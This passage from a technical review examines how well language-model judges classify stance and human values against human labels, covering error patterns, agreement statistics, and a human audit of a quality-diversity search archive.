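| Llama 3.3 70B | 90 | 72 |
| SetFit, a small model trained on labelled examples | 91 | 62 |
| A small zero-shot model | 88 | 50 |

All five classifiers did about equally well at recognising political news. The large language models were clearly better than the others at classifying stance, though much less accurate than they were at recognising political news. The human coders also agreed less about stance, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.54 and 0.62, compared with 0.83 for political news. Claude's kappa with the coders' majority label was 0.64. This does not show that Claude matches a human coder, because the majority label of five coders is more stable than any one coder's label. But because the coders disagreed so often, some of Claude's apparent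 errors are probably defensible readings.

### Where the errors fall

Strong models rarely confuse support with opposition. On 2,584 Chinese conversation records, Li and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 swapped "favor" and "against" 35 times and confused "neutral" with one of those labels 620 times. Claude Sonnet 5 made 101 errors of the first kind and 609 of the second.

Even rare errors matter to an archive, because one mislabelled answer can fill a cell that should be empty. The 35 swaps between "for" and "against" are about 1.4% of the records. At that rate, if the errors were independent, there would be about a three in four chance that at least one of 100 "for" answers was labelled "against". Errors involving neutral are far more common, so a few dozen answers would often be enough to fill a cell falsely.

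The models' usual mistake is to assign a stance where human labellers found none. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2026) found this tendency under every prompt tested, and GPT-5.2 was among the leading models that showed it most strongly. In StanceEval, systems assigned a stance to news headlines, factual reports about regulations and rhetorical questions. Albalawi and colleagues partly attribute this to the ranking, which gave teams little reason to label the "none" class accurately.

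The opposite bias also occurs. Puschmann and Meyer cite a 2024 study by Rogers and Zhang in which models labelled social-media posts about the war in Ukraine neutral more often than human coders did. Researchers therefore have to measure the direction of the error for each judge and topic.

Part of the trouble is that "neutral" covers several different things. Li and colleagues' instructions apply it to texts that show no stance, are unrelated to the target, merely report information or are too ambiguous to classify. On VAST, whose neutral class includes unrelated texts, GPT-5.6 did better on neutral than on either stance, presumably because unrelated texts are easy to spot. Texts that argue both sides are much harder, and three-label schemes have no separate label for them. Conditional support, such as the "yes, but" answer about disabled residents, raises the same difficulty. Many Arabic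 tweets about women driving backed the reform only under strict conditions, which Albalawi and colleagues suggest as one reason why scores on that target were lower.

Judges also miss stances that a writer only implies. When Dai and colleagues asked directly for a label, GPT-4o-mini scored 31.6 on tweets about atheism, where the stance is often implicit. It scored 74.4 when given examples of reasoning. Sarcasm can also mislead judges, for example when Arabic-speaking users offer mock congratulations on a policy they oppose.

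Some texts never name their target, such as tweets against electric cars that complained about the power grid or the price of a new battery without mentioning the cars. Beck and colleagues had a model write a short description of each target and added it to the prompt, which raised zero-shot scores on SemEval-2016 by an average of 5 points. This improvement would take little extra work in a search, because all the answers address the same question and can share one description.

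The form of the target matters too. GPT-5.6 scored 78.0 on the Chinese conversations when the target was a noun phrase and 70.7 when it was a full claim. The positions in most archives built around a debatable question are full claims, such as "The city should expand its car-free streets."

### From short posts to model answers

Most texts in these datasets are tweets and other short posts. A language model's answer may be several paragraphs long, concede points to both sides and end in a qualified recommendation. Such answers could be easier to label, because they often state a conclusion outright, or harder, because their hedging puts them close to neutral. The benchmark scores don't measure which effect is stronger, so agreement on model-written answers has to be tested separately. The German news paragraphs are probably the most similar to model-written answers, since journalists also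 tend to avoid taking sides openly, but there are only 264 of them and the tests date from early 2025.

High scores on older datasets may also be partly due to memorisation. The SemEval-2016 labels have been public for a decade, so a model's training data could have included them. Puschmann and Meyer used new German data to rule this out. A search produces new texts, which have no existing labels for a judge to have memorised.

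In *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions during the Israel–Gaza war, a model matched the human label 87% of the time, but one annotator supplied all the labels. We therefore can't tell how many of the remaining 13% are the model's mistakes and how many are texts for which a second annotator would have chosen the model's label.

None of these tests separates mild support from strong support, so a judge could score 100 on all of them and still put moderate answers in the "strongly for" cell.

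## Value classification tested against human labels

Values are harder to label than stance because a judge must choose among ten or more labels with unclear boundaries, rather than the usual three for stance, and because many texts appeal to several values or to none.

Most of this research uses a scheme by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who proposed ten basic values in 1992. The table gives short definitions from Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*

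| Broad group | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | self-direction | independent thought and action |
| | stimulation | novelty and excitement |
| | hedonism | pleasure |
| Self-enhancement | achievement | success through competence |
| | power | status and control |
| Conservation | security | safety and stability |
| | conformity | restraint under social norms |
| | tradition | respect for inherited customs |
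| Self-transcendence | benevolence | welfare of people close to oneself |
| | universalism | welfare of all people and nature |

The values form a circle, so universalism, at the bottom of the table, is next to self-direction at the top. Neighbouring values express compatible motives, while opposite values conflict. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) explain in *Whose Values?* that the circle is a continuum, like the circle of colours. A judge separating tradition from conformity therefore faces much the same problem as someone sorting paint into blue and green. In 2012 Schwartz and his colleagues refined the scheme into 19 values, for example by dividing security into personal and societal security.

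### One label or several

The answer about car-free streets that says "My mother's carers have to park outside her door" appeals to benevolence, but a reader could also see a concern for her security. Single-label classification, also called multiclass, makes the judge pick exactly one value. Multi-label classification has the judge decide on each value separately, so a text can have none, one or several.

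An archive with one cell per value needs a single label for each answer. With multiple labels, the search would have to store copies of an answer in several cells or use a separate cell for every combination of values, which makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cells for ten values. Single labels keep the grid small, but when two values are defensible, a judge that picks the one missing from the human label is marked wrong.

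### Which values models confuse

In July 2026, Chetvergov and colleagues published a test of single-label value classification on 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each value. Two language models had labelled a large pool of texts, and the team used only those where both models chose the same value. Two people then labelled each text independently.

These judgments matched the reference label 78.1% of the time (kappa 0.756). The two people agreed with each other on only 624 texts (62.4%, kappa 0.582), but on 611 of those they both chose the reference label, which was the models' choice. Selecting texts on which two models agreed probably raised agreement, since such texts tend to be clear examples.

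Across the 20 models with usable output, the first choice matched the reference label 68.3% of the time, and the first three choices included it 89.2% of the time. The best model, Gemma-4-26B, matched it on the first choice 85.9% of the time. That is higher than the human figure, but models also produced the reference labels, so Gemma may just label values the way those models do. The prompt listed the values by name, without definitions.

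About half of the errors (50.9%) were between neighbours on the circle. Given how often each model used each label, chance would have produced 24.4%. Several confusions ran mostly in one direction:

| Reference value | Model's label | Share of texts | Same error in reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| universalism | benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% |
| stimulation | hedonism | 18.2% | 14.5% |
| conformity | security | 16.5% | 1.9% |
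| tradition | conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% |

Models also labelled security as power about four times as often as chance would predict. Their most common type of mistake was treating a claim about everyone as one about kindness between individuals. For example, a model could label "Rich or poor, everyone has an equal right to the street" as benevolence.

Errors this frequent do more damage than the 1% rates in the earlier calculations. If the search finds ten universalist answers and no benevolent ones, and errors are independent, the judge has a 97% chance of wrongly putting at least one answer in the benevolence cell. Errors can also empty a cell. The models recognised only 47.5% of the universalist texts, so if the search found three universalist answers, the judge would misclassify all of them about 14% of the time. Even if the search found equal numbers of answers for every value, more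 than a quarter of the answers labelled as benevolence would belong under other values.

Individual models differ widely around these averages. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B labelled 80% of the universalist texts as benevolence. Granite-3.3-8B labelled 66% of the stimulation texts as hedonism, while SOLAR-10.7B labelled 71% of the hedonist texts as stimulation. Models from the same family were hardly more alike in their errors than models from different families.

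### How far people agree

People agree much less about texts that nobody selected for clarity. Epstein and colleagues had 1,079 Americans rate posts from X for all 19 values, on a scale from 0 to 6. For an average post, the rank correlation was 0.20 between two people's ratings and 0.165 between a person's ratings and those of GPT-4o, prompted without examples. Because most ratings are zero, this measure penalizes small disagreements heavily. If two people each see a different faint value in a post, their correlation is about −0.05, even though they agree that the other 17 values are absent.

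Some of the disagreement comes from the annotators themselves. For eight of the 19 values, how strongly annotators held the value helped predict whether they saw it in a post. A reference label can therefore depend on who annotated the post.

*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) studied 4,503 of the same posts. Its language-model labeller had a typical error of 1.45 points against the average human rating, compared with 1.74 for a single annotator. This is compatible with the GPT-4o result, despite the apparent contradiction, because a judge can be close to the average reader while disagreeing with many individual readers.

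Even specialists find it difficult to classify the values in long texts. In *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?* (2026), six experts picked the main values in each of 12 interviews, and their agreement was low (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.389).

There is little evidence on texts written by language models, which most resemble an archive's entries, but it is more encouraging. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) used GPT-4.1-mini to detect values and GPT-4.1 to decide whether the text supported or opposed them. On 240 examples, their combined labels agreed with human labels at a kappa of about 0.62. Two people agreed with each other at 0.75 on whether a value was present, and at 0.81 when its direction was also counted. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) checked Gemini 2.5 Flash on 100 model-written judgments and found overlap with human labels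 equivalent to sharing three or four values out of five.

### When a text expresses no value

A multi-label judge also has to decide how strongly a text must appeal to a value for the label to apply. Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, show how much models differ on this. They collected 588 morals that people in 14 language groups wrote for 14 stories, and 392 that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote for the same stories. Both models then labelled every moral for each of the ten values.

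| Share of morals with none of the ten values | GPT-4o as annotator | Gemini as annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 35.9% | 4.8% |
| Model-written | 2.6% | 0.1% |

GPT-4o and Gemini labeled the same texts under the same instructions, so the difference between the two columns comes only from the annotator. GPT-4o labeled 17.3% of the human-written morals as expressing security, while Gemini labeled 65.1% that way. The rates for all ten values add up to an average of 0.8 values per human-written moral for GPT-4o and 2.4 for Gemini.

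If a search files an answer under every value the answer expresses, this difference between the judges would change the measured coverage. The same 20 answers, drawn at random from morals like the human-written ones, would fill an average of 6.9 of the ten value cells at GPT-4o's rates and 9.4 at Gemini's.

The study has no human value labels, so it can't establish which annotator's labels are closer to those of human readers. Some of Gemini's labels look generous, such as tradition for a moral about internal division bringing down a civilisation. But GPT-4o's threshold could equally be too strict. Gemini labelled "Even in adversity, one can find strength and create something new" as achievement, and GPT-4o did not.

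Either annotator would leave few entries in an archive of model-written answers without a value, but the threshold for assigning one would still matter. GPT-4o found an average of 1.7 values in the morals it had written, while Gemini found 2.9 in the same morals. A judge that must assign exactly one value to every text, with no "none" option, hides such differences in threshold. GPT-4.1-mini had that option when Chetvergov and colleagues built their dataset, and it chose "none" for 12% to 31% of the texts that the other model had assigned to a given value.

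Comparisons between groups of texts were more reliable than the rates. The two annotators gave the same yes-or-no answer 85.3% of the time, and their rankings of the values by frequency were similar, with a correlation of 0.867. Wu and Piper report that the rank order of the differences between human and model morals was also consistent across annotators. For both annotators, the values that GPT-4o's morals over-represented most were security, self-direction, benevolence and universalism. Power and hedonism were rarer in model-written morals than in human ones.

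The agreement is imperfect, though. Wu and Piper list achievement among the values that models under-represent, but by Gemini's labels it was slightly more common in the models' morals. The size of a difference also depended on the annotator. Security was more common in GPT-4o's morals than in the human ones by 28 percentage points according to one annotator and 8 according to the other. Comparing two archives is therefore safer than reporting the coverage of one, provided that the same judge labels both.

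### Trained and hybrid classifiers

ValueEval, a series of competitions, is the standard test of multi-label value detection. The 2023 edition used short arguments and 20 value labels based on Schwartz's refined scheme. The winning team combined several small models trained on labelled arguments and reached an F1 score of 0.56.

*EAVIT* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) combines a fine-tuned Llama 2 model with a prompted GPT-4o. The Llama 2 model labels each argument five times. The system accepts values that appear in all five runs, drops those that never appear, and sends the rest to GPT-4o with their definitions. GPT-4o then checks about three values per argument instead of 20.

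This hybrid reached an F1 of 0.69, compared with 0.52 to 0.58 for GPT-4o alone. Its 94% accuracy mostly reflects values it correctly marked as absent. Zhu and colleagues also found that models asked about one value at a time answered "relevant" more than 60% of the time, a tendency that would lead a judge to mark too many values as present. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the rate to about 40%.

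Scores on the 2024 edition are far lower. It uses single sentences from news articles and political manifestos. About half of the sentences express no value, and 6% express more than one. *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) reports a macro-F1 of 0.314 for the best trained model and 0.241 for the best prompted models. The prompted models were open models from 2024 and 2025 and received no labelled examples, so current judges may do better. Adding relevant definitions and contrasts between values to the prompt raised every prompted model's score, by about 0.02 on average, and a search could easily do the same.

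The 2023 and 2024 scores aren't comparable, because a sentence gives a judge less information than a whole argument. Archived answers are more like whole arguments.

Trained classifiers lose much of their advantage on unfamiliar material. *MoVa* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared fine-tuned classifiers with prompted models on language models' answers to adversarial questions. Two fine-tuned models did best on the kind of text they had trained on, but plain prompts to GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 did best on a different kind, with an accuracy of 87%. A search on a new question produces unfamiliar texts, so a prompted judge is probably the better default unless someone labels examples for that question.

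### Would broader value groups help?

Half of the errors are between neighbouring values, so merging neighbours should remove many of them. When Chetvergov and colleagues counted only the four broad groups, accuracy rose from 68.3% to 82.0%. Some of that gain is because guessing is easier with four options. Corrected for chance, agreement rises from about 0.65 to 0.76.

The improvement is limited because 55.5% of the errors crossed a group boundary. Neighbouring values can belong to different groups, as security and power do. The errors that crossed a boundary also overstated openness to change by 4.9 percentage points and understated conservation by 3.0.

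Coverage measured with broader groups would also be unreliable, because about 17% of the texts were still assigned to the wrong group. If these errors are independent and spread evenly over the other three groups, then among 50 answers that all belong to one group, there is about a 95% chance that at least one would be wrongly assigned to a given other group, making that empty group look covered.

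Trained classifiers show a similar pattern. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?*, tested them on broad groups of values using the 2024 sentences. The best macro-F1 ranged from 0.42 for openness to change versus conservation to 0.58 for growth versus self-protection, another two-way split of Schwartz's circle of values. Scores for individual values were mostly around 0.3. Predicting the group first and then choosing only among its values did not reliably help, because choosing the wrong group ruled out the right value.

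Merging values reduces the variety of reasons, which the archive is meant to preserve. With four groups and three stances, an archive has 12 cells instead of 30. An answer in favor of keeping cars out to prevent deaths would compete with one in favor of returning the street to its traditional market, because both belong to conservation, and the archive would keep only one of them.

Another option is a scheme based on how language models write. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derived five factors from models' outputs: social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality. Such a scheme may suit model-written text, but it could leave out distinctions that matter to people. A more targeted option is to merge only the pairs of values that the chosen judge confuses. For Qwen2.5-Coder-14B,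 that would mean combining universalism with benevolence, but the labels would then no longer separate justice for everyone from care for one's own family.

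## Checks of stance judges on answers written by language models

Researchers who study the political opinions of language models have to sort responses much as an archive does. They ask a model a contested question, let it answer freely and have a judge classify the answer's stance. Some also ask people to label a sample of the answers. These samples resemble archive entries more closely than tweets do, although no search has selected the answers by their scores.

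Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, tested whether politically loaded wording shifts a model's answers. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested whether models adapt to the opinions and identities users disclose. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) measured how much models support restricting rights.

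| Study | Answers checked | Scale | Human annotators | Agreement between judge and people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macmillan-Scott and colleagues | 200, up to 50 words each | 1 to 5 | 3 from the research team | r = 0.85; exact 64.0%; within one point 95.0%; same side 80.5% |
| Fu and colleagues | 100, up to 200 words each | people −3 to +3, judges −10 to +10 | 3 volunteers from the lab | r = 0.626 |
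| *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* | 100 | 1 to 5 | 2 graduate students | exact 80% and 62%; within one point 97% and 98% |

The first study compared the median of three judges with the median of its annotators, and the second compared means. The third compared a single judge, GPT-4.1, with each annotator separately. The statistic r is the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when the judge's scores rise in a straight line with people's scores and 0 when there is no linear relation.

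### Which side of neutral

The "same side" figure is the share of answers that the judge and the people put in the same category: against, neutral or for. It matters most for filing answers by stance, because a simple archive would use those three categories. Of the 200 answers that Macmillan-Scott and colleagues checked, the judge would file 39 under a different category from the one people chose.

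The 95% figure counts most of these errors as near agreement, although the archive puts the answers in the wrong cell. Only 10 answers had scores more than one point apart, so at least 29 of the 39 errors came from a difference of exactly one point. A one-point difference can change the category only if one score is neutral and the other is a mild stance. If the archive had a separate cell for each of the five scores, it would misfile 72 answers, or 36%.

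The human-rights study shows how lenient it is to count scores within one point of each other as agreement. GPT-4.1's scores exactly matched one annotator's 18 percentage points more often than the other's, but were within one point of each annotator's almost equally often. On a five-point scale, a judge that gave every answer a 3 would be within one point of people on every answer they scored 2, 3 or 4.

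The human labels are themselves uncertain. In *Framing the Narrative*, any two of the three annotators put an answer on the same side 75.9% of the time on average. One annotator agreed less with the other two, apparently because that person tended to rate hedged answers as neutral. The two annotators in the human-rights study gave the same score to 56% of answers, with a kappa of 0.43. They agreed on only two of the 11 answers written by GPT-4o (18%). Some of the judges' apparent errors are therefore defensible readings, as with the German news paragraphs.

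### High correlation, wrong cells

Correlation measures whether a judge ranks and spaces answers as people do, so a judge can correlate well with people and still draw the line between neutral and support in a different place. The table gives made-up scores for four answers about car-free streets, where 1 and 2 mean opposition, 3 means neutral, and 4 and 5 mean support.

| Answer | People | Judge A | Judge B |
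|---|---|---|---|
| "Never close a street to cars." | 1, against | 2, against | 2, against |
| "Leave most streets as they are." | 2, against | 3, neutral | 1, against |
| "It depends on the street." | 3, neutral | 4, for | 3, neutral |
| "Close most of the centre to cars." | 4, for | 5, for | 5, for |
| Correlation with people | | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Answers in the right cell | | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

Judge A scores every answer one point higher than people do. Its scores therefore correlate perfectly with theirs and are all within one point of them, but it puts half the answers in the wrong cell. Judge B's scores have a lower correlation with people's, but it puts every answer in the right cell. Coverage would not distinguish the two judges, because both fill all three cells.

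Even without such a shift, a high correlation leaves many answers on the wrong side. Suppose an archive has only two cells, divided at the average score, and the scores of people and judge follow a joint bell curve. The probability that both put an answer on the same side is then

P(same side) = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

This is about 82% with r = 0.85 and about 72% with r = 0.626. Real scores on a five-point scale do not follow a bell curve, so these figures are only a guide.

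Two judges in *Framing the Narrative* matched people's choice of side about equally often, even though one correlated better with the human consensus. Command A had a correlation of 0.87 and Llama 4 Scout had 0.80, but Llama put 80.9% of answers on the same side as people and Command A put 79.9%, a difference of only about two answers.

The study's main results show the same problem on a larger scale. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues asked each question in two wordings, for instance with "illegal immigrants" in one and "undocumented migrants" in the other, and measured how far the answers moved. Using one judge instead of the panel changed the average movement by only 0.09 points. But when different judges classified the same answers from seven open-weight models, the share of question pairs in which the answer switched sides ranged from 7.8% with Command A to 20.5% with Llama 4 Scout. Researchers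 who want an average can therefore use a judge that draws the line between stances slightly wrong, but such a judge is unsuitable for an archive that classifies each answer by stance.

### Why one check gave 0.85 and the other 0.63

Sampling is the most obvious cause. Fu and colleagues deliberately chose answers from the condition in which their judges agreed least, where the prompt disclosed both the user's identity and opinion. In that condition, rank correlations between pairs of judges on how far an answer had shifted ranged from 0.38 to 0.76. On baseline answers, written without information about the user, the judges' scores correlated at 0.91 or more. The figure of 0.626 therefore comes from a stress test, while the sample in *Framing the Narrative* was balanced across topics and chosen without regard to how much the judges agreed.

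The spread of stances could matter just as much. If the answers' true positions move closer together while the judge's errors stay the same size, the correlation falls because the errors are larger relative to the differences between answers. In a simple model where the judge's score is the people's score plus an independent error, r = 0.85 means that the people's scores spread about 1.6 times as widely as the errors. Halving that spread lowers r to 0.63 with no change in the judge. Half of the answers in *Framing the Narrative* responded to leading questions, such as how immigration depresses wages, which tend to produce clear positions. Fu and colleagues do not report how widely the stances in their sample spread, so this explanation remains untested.

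The different scales explain little by themselves, because converting a range of −3 to +3 into one of −10 to +10 leaves a correlation unchanged. The correlation could change if people and judges use the scales differently, for instance if judges give extreme scores to answers that people consider moderate. One of Fu and colleagues' examples suggests that this could happen. The answer criticised air-quality rules for burdening small businesses, but called them well-intentioned and proposed a balance between the environment and local economies. The judges gave it an average of +8.5, in the band for texts that explicitly prioritise right-leaning values, though many readers would place it closer to the centre.

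Topic and target probably contribute as well. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues scored short answers for or against a side in a named dispute, such as gun control or Brexit. Fu and colleagues scored longer answers on a general left–right scale, across 30 subjects that included land use and internet access, where it is less obvious what counts as left or right. The general scale is hard to apply when answers mix the sides. When crowd workers instead chose the more left-leaning of two responses written to represent opposite sides, their majority matched the intended label on 93.5% of 450 items.

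An archive built around one question has a named target, so its classification task is more like the one in *Framing the Narrative*. But a search that tries to fill neighbouring cells will produce many answers near the borders between them, and those answers resemble Fu and colleagues' harder sample.

### Agreement among judges

Many studies compare judges only with one another. Chalkidis (2026), in *Templated or fully synthetic?*, had DeepSeek V4 Pro, Mistral Large 3 and Nemotron 3 Ultra score answers from GPT-5.4 mini and Grok 4.3 on six political topics. Some prompts came from templates, such as "What is your opinion on X?", and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the others to sound like real users. Krippendorff's alpha among the judges was 0.91 for answers to the templated prompts and 0.82 for the model-written ones. Chalkidis attributes the lower agreement to more hedged and nuanced answers, which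 are harder to place on a five-point scale.

Neither figure measures accuracy, as Chalkidis acknowledges. Judges that share a systematic error, such as calling every "yes, but" answer neutral, will agree on the wrong label, and models trained on similar text may well share such errors. The same limit applies to *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gave the same label to 93.9% of 27,828 answers (kappa 0.885). Their stance scores correlated at 0.923 on the answers that both scored. The study excluded the other 6.1%, about 1,700 answers, from its stance analyses. An archive that did the same would lose the answers on which its judges disagree, which could include the only entries for a rare position.

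Disagreement between judges limits how accurate they can be, because two judges that put an answer in different categories cannot both be right. In *Framing the Narrative*, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 4 Scout chose the same category for only 39.7% of the answers from three commercial models (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite). Their average accuracy on these answers could be at most about 70%, even if both were right whenever they agreed and one was right whenever they disagreed. For answers from open-weight models, they agreed 70.2% of the time, which allows an average accuracy of up to about 85%.

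The human check covered only the open-weight models' answers, so its 80.5% is probably too high for an archive of answers from a recent commercial model. The three judges are also older models, and stronger ones might classify these answers better.

Alpha also depends on the spread of stances. It was 0.60 for answers to Chalkidis's templated prompts about the war in Ukraine, compared with 0.91 overall. Chalkidis suspects that the judges' own political leanings reduced agreement, since it was lowest on this topic and DeepSeek, the only Chinese model among the judges, deviated most from the other two. But both tested models' answers leaned towards Ukraine on average under every type of templated prompt, including prompts that took Russia's side. Such one-sided answers lower alpha even if the judges disagree no more often than usual, because alpha corrects for chance agreement.

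Chalkidis instructs the judges to give the highest score only to answers that mention no opposing view. An answer that mostly supports one side but adds a qualification gets the next score down, so "Yes, but let disabled residents drive to their doors" counts as support. A passionate argument that concedes one point therefore ranks below a bland one that concedes nothing. A cell labelled "strongly for" would then contain one-sided answers, which are not always the most forceful ones.

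### A classifier trained on model answers

Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, trained a classifier instead of prompting a judge. They had collected 88,110 answers that 11 models gave to political statements. Their first classifier, BART-Large, a small model from 2019, had not been trained on labelled examples of such answers and did poorly. One of the researchers then labelled 1,320 answers as "agree", "disagree", "neutral" or "unrelated", and the team trained the classifier on them.

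For the test, two annotators labelled another 264 answers, with a kappa of 0.68, and resolved their differences by discussion. Training roughly doubled the classifier's macro-F1 to 0.93, but that score covers only the 182 answers on which it was at least 90% confident. Based on the published figures for each label, it was right on about 170 of those. If it were right on half of the other 82, its accuracy on the whole test would be about 80%.

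Setting uncertain answers aside would keep some misplaced answers out of archive cells that should be empty, but it might also exclude sincere answers that are hedged. The doubled score is weak evidence against prompted judges, because the untrained baseline was far less capable than any current model. It is more useful as evidence that about 1,300 labelled answers can be enough to adapt a small classifier to a particular kind of text.

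### Samples too small for rare errors

Some validation samples are very small. *Whose Side Are You On?* (the benchmark based on politicians' posts, not the Reddit study of the same title mentioned earlier) checked its stance judge on 35 cases from seven models and ten countries. The two annotators saw the judge's label and decided whether it was correct, which may have made them more likely to accept it. If they had accepted 32 of the 35 labels (91%), the 95% confidence interval would be about 78% to 97%.

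Even 200 answers give only a rough estimate. The 80.5% in *Framing the Narrative* has a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points. The check used 20 answers on each of ten topics, so the margin for a single topic would be about 17 points. A judge could do much worse on one topic than on the rest, and the check might not detect it.

Coverage depends on even rarer errors. If people check 200 answers that belong under "for" and find that the judge labelled none of them "strongly for", the true rate of that error could still be as high as 1.5%, at the 95% confidence level. In the five-cell example, a rate of 1% was usually enough to fill both empty end cells.

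## Human audits of archives and viewpoint coverage

In an audit of an archive, people label texts that a search has generated, filed and kept. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* reported such an audit in 2023. Its judge was far weaker than current models, so the agreement figures are mostly of historical interest. But the audit also changed how well the search appeared to have performed, which could happen with any judge.

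### The QDAIF audit

Six raters read 140 texts, in 28 sets of five. Two raters independently annotated each text, for a total of 280 annotations. The texts were opinions about plant-based food and stories about a spy and a politician. Four of the sets came from runs that sorted texts by sentence embeddings instead of a language-model judge. Raters gave each text a quality score from 1 to 5 and one of three labels. For opinions, the labels were positive, negative and a third for texts that showed neither. The raters saw only the texts and the instructions, so they didn't know how the search had sorted each text.

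The search used 20 bins, which the team merged into three categories to match the raters' labels. Bins 0 to 8 became one category, bins 9 and 10 the neutral one, and bins 11 to 19 the opposite of the first. The five texts in each set came from bins 0, 6, 9, 13 and 19, or from the nearest filled bin if one of these was empty.

| Comparison | Same label |
|---|---|
| Two raters | 73% |
| Judge and one rater | 73% |
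| Judge and both raters, where the raters agreed | 82% |
| The same, where neither rater chose neutral | 95% |

The judge agreed with a person as often as two people agreed with each other. If the judge and the person both used the labels in the proportions the sampling aimed for (40%, 20% and 40%), chance agreement would be 36%, and 73% agreement would mean a kappa of about 0.58. The percentages also imply that when two people chose different labels, the judge matched one of them in roughly 90% of cases or more. Many of the judge's apparent errors were therefore on texts that people also labeled differently.

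The 95% figure leaves out the texts that are hardest to file. Among the texts on which the raters agreed, most of the judge's errors must have involved the neutral category. If the raters called a fifth of those texts neutral, the judge agreed with them on only about 30% of the neutral ones. Merging the categories also made the audit easier than the filing it was meant to check. A text that belonged in bin 0 but landed in bin 8 counts as correct, so the audit can't show whether the judge could distinguish 20 degrees of sentiment.

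### What happened to the headline result

QDAIF had a significantly higher QD score than every baseline on the opinion and story tasks, based on the judge's own scores. The audit produced a human version of this score by averaging the quality ratings within each category that a rater found in a set, then adding up the category averages. The published figures are consistent with a maximum of 1, for perfect quality in all three categories. Each method's figure in the table is an average over one opinion set and two story sets, or 15 texts.

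| Method | Human QD score | Quality rating | Judge and rater agree | Two raters agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QDAIF | 0.772 | 3.90 | 83% | 80% |
| Fixed few-shot prompt | 0.767 | 4.13 | 80% | 87% |
| Same examples, shuffled | 0.696 | 3.50 | 70% | 67% |
| Search for quality only | 0.650 | 3.53 | 63% | 73% |
| Random search | 0.606 | 3.30 | 73% | 60% |

The fixed few-shot prompt involves no search and shows the model the same three hand-written examples each time. People rated its texts higher in quality than QDAIF's, and its human QD score was only 0.005 lower. One rater could close that gap by changing one quality score by one point, because in a category with two texts that change moves a method's score by about 0.006. On QDAIF's opinion set, the two raters' human QD scores differed by 0.167.

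This near tie is consistent with the claim that QDAIF filled more of the 20 bins. The three examples in the fixed prompt were positive, neutral and negative, so the prompt could easily produce all three categories while leaving many bins empty. Raters also couldn't see these gaps, because an empty bin was represented by a text from the nearest filled one. But the audit provides no evidence that a reader would notice the extra variety. QDAIF's lead over the other three methods was larger, between 0.08 and 0.17.

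Fifteen texts per method are too few to detect small differences between methods. For QDAIF, two raters agreed on 12 of 15 texts, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 55% to 93% for the agreement rate. Shuffling the three examples in the prompt lowered the human QD score by 0.071, but the sample is too small to show how much of that drop was due to chance.

The raters were co-authors and selected colleagues. People who work together may share an understanding of what "neutral" means, so strangers might have agreed less often with one another and with the judge. Favouritism is a less likely problem, because the source of each text was hidden and a bias towards QDAIF would hardly have produced a near tie.

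### An overall figure that hides the diversity labels

In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026) trained two small models to write more varied stories. Their measure of variety is similar to an archive's coverage. A judge assigns each story one of nine genres, one of three tones and one of three styles, and coverage is the share of these categories that appear among ten stories written for the same prompt. In a check on 100 samples, the judge agreed with people 89.9% of the time, and people agreed with one another 91.6% of the time.

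Those totals average seven measures, four of which are quality checks, such as whether a story is complete. The diversity labels do worse:

| Measure | Judge and people | People with one another |
|---|---|---|
| Genre | 82.7% | 80.6% |
| Tone | 81.7% | 84.6% |
| Style | 91.7% | 89.3% |
| Average of these three | 85.4% | 84.8% |
| Average of the four quality checks | 93.2% | 96.7% |

The judge seems to do slightly better than people on genre and style, but the two columns aren't comparable. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos point out that they compared the judge with the combined human label, but compared people with each other. Suppose there are two possible labels, and three people and a judge each choose the right one 80% of the time, independently. Two people then agree on 68% of texts. The majority of the three is right on about 90%, so the judge agrees with it on about 74% and scores higher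 than a person who is equally accurate.

A 17% disagreement on genre could also distort coverage. If ten stories all belonged to one genre and the judge's errors were spread evenly over the other eight genres, the set would appear to contain about 2.6 genres. The original Llama model's stories averaged 1.9, so the errors on its stories must be rarer or less scattered than in this example, perhaps because the judge makes the same mistake on similar stories. After training, the average rose to 3.4. The paper doesn't report agreement separately for each model, so some of that increase could come from the trained model's stories being harder to classify.

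Three people also rated whole sets of five stories for diversity, on a scale from 1 to 5. The table compares their ratings with the judge's coverage for three training methods, including the paper's own, DivLM.

| Method | Coverage by the judge | Diversity rated by people | Quality rated by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQO | 0.447 | 2.82 | 4.01 |
| DDPO | 0.617 | 2.95 | 1.79 |
| DivLM | 0.672 | 3.87 | 4.02 |

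People ranked the methods in the same order as the judge but spaced them differently. DDPO is close to DivLM in the judge's coverage scores, but people rated it barely above DQO. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos suggest that people give little credit for variety when the stories are bad. An overall diversity rating is therefore a useful second check on an archive, but it can't replace labels for individual texts.

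### Taking the viewpoints from people

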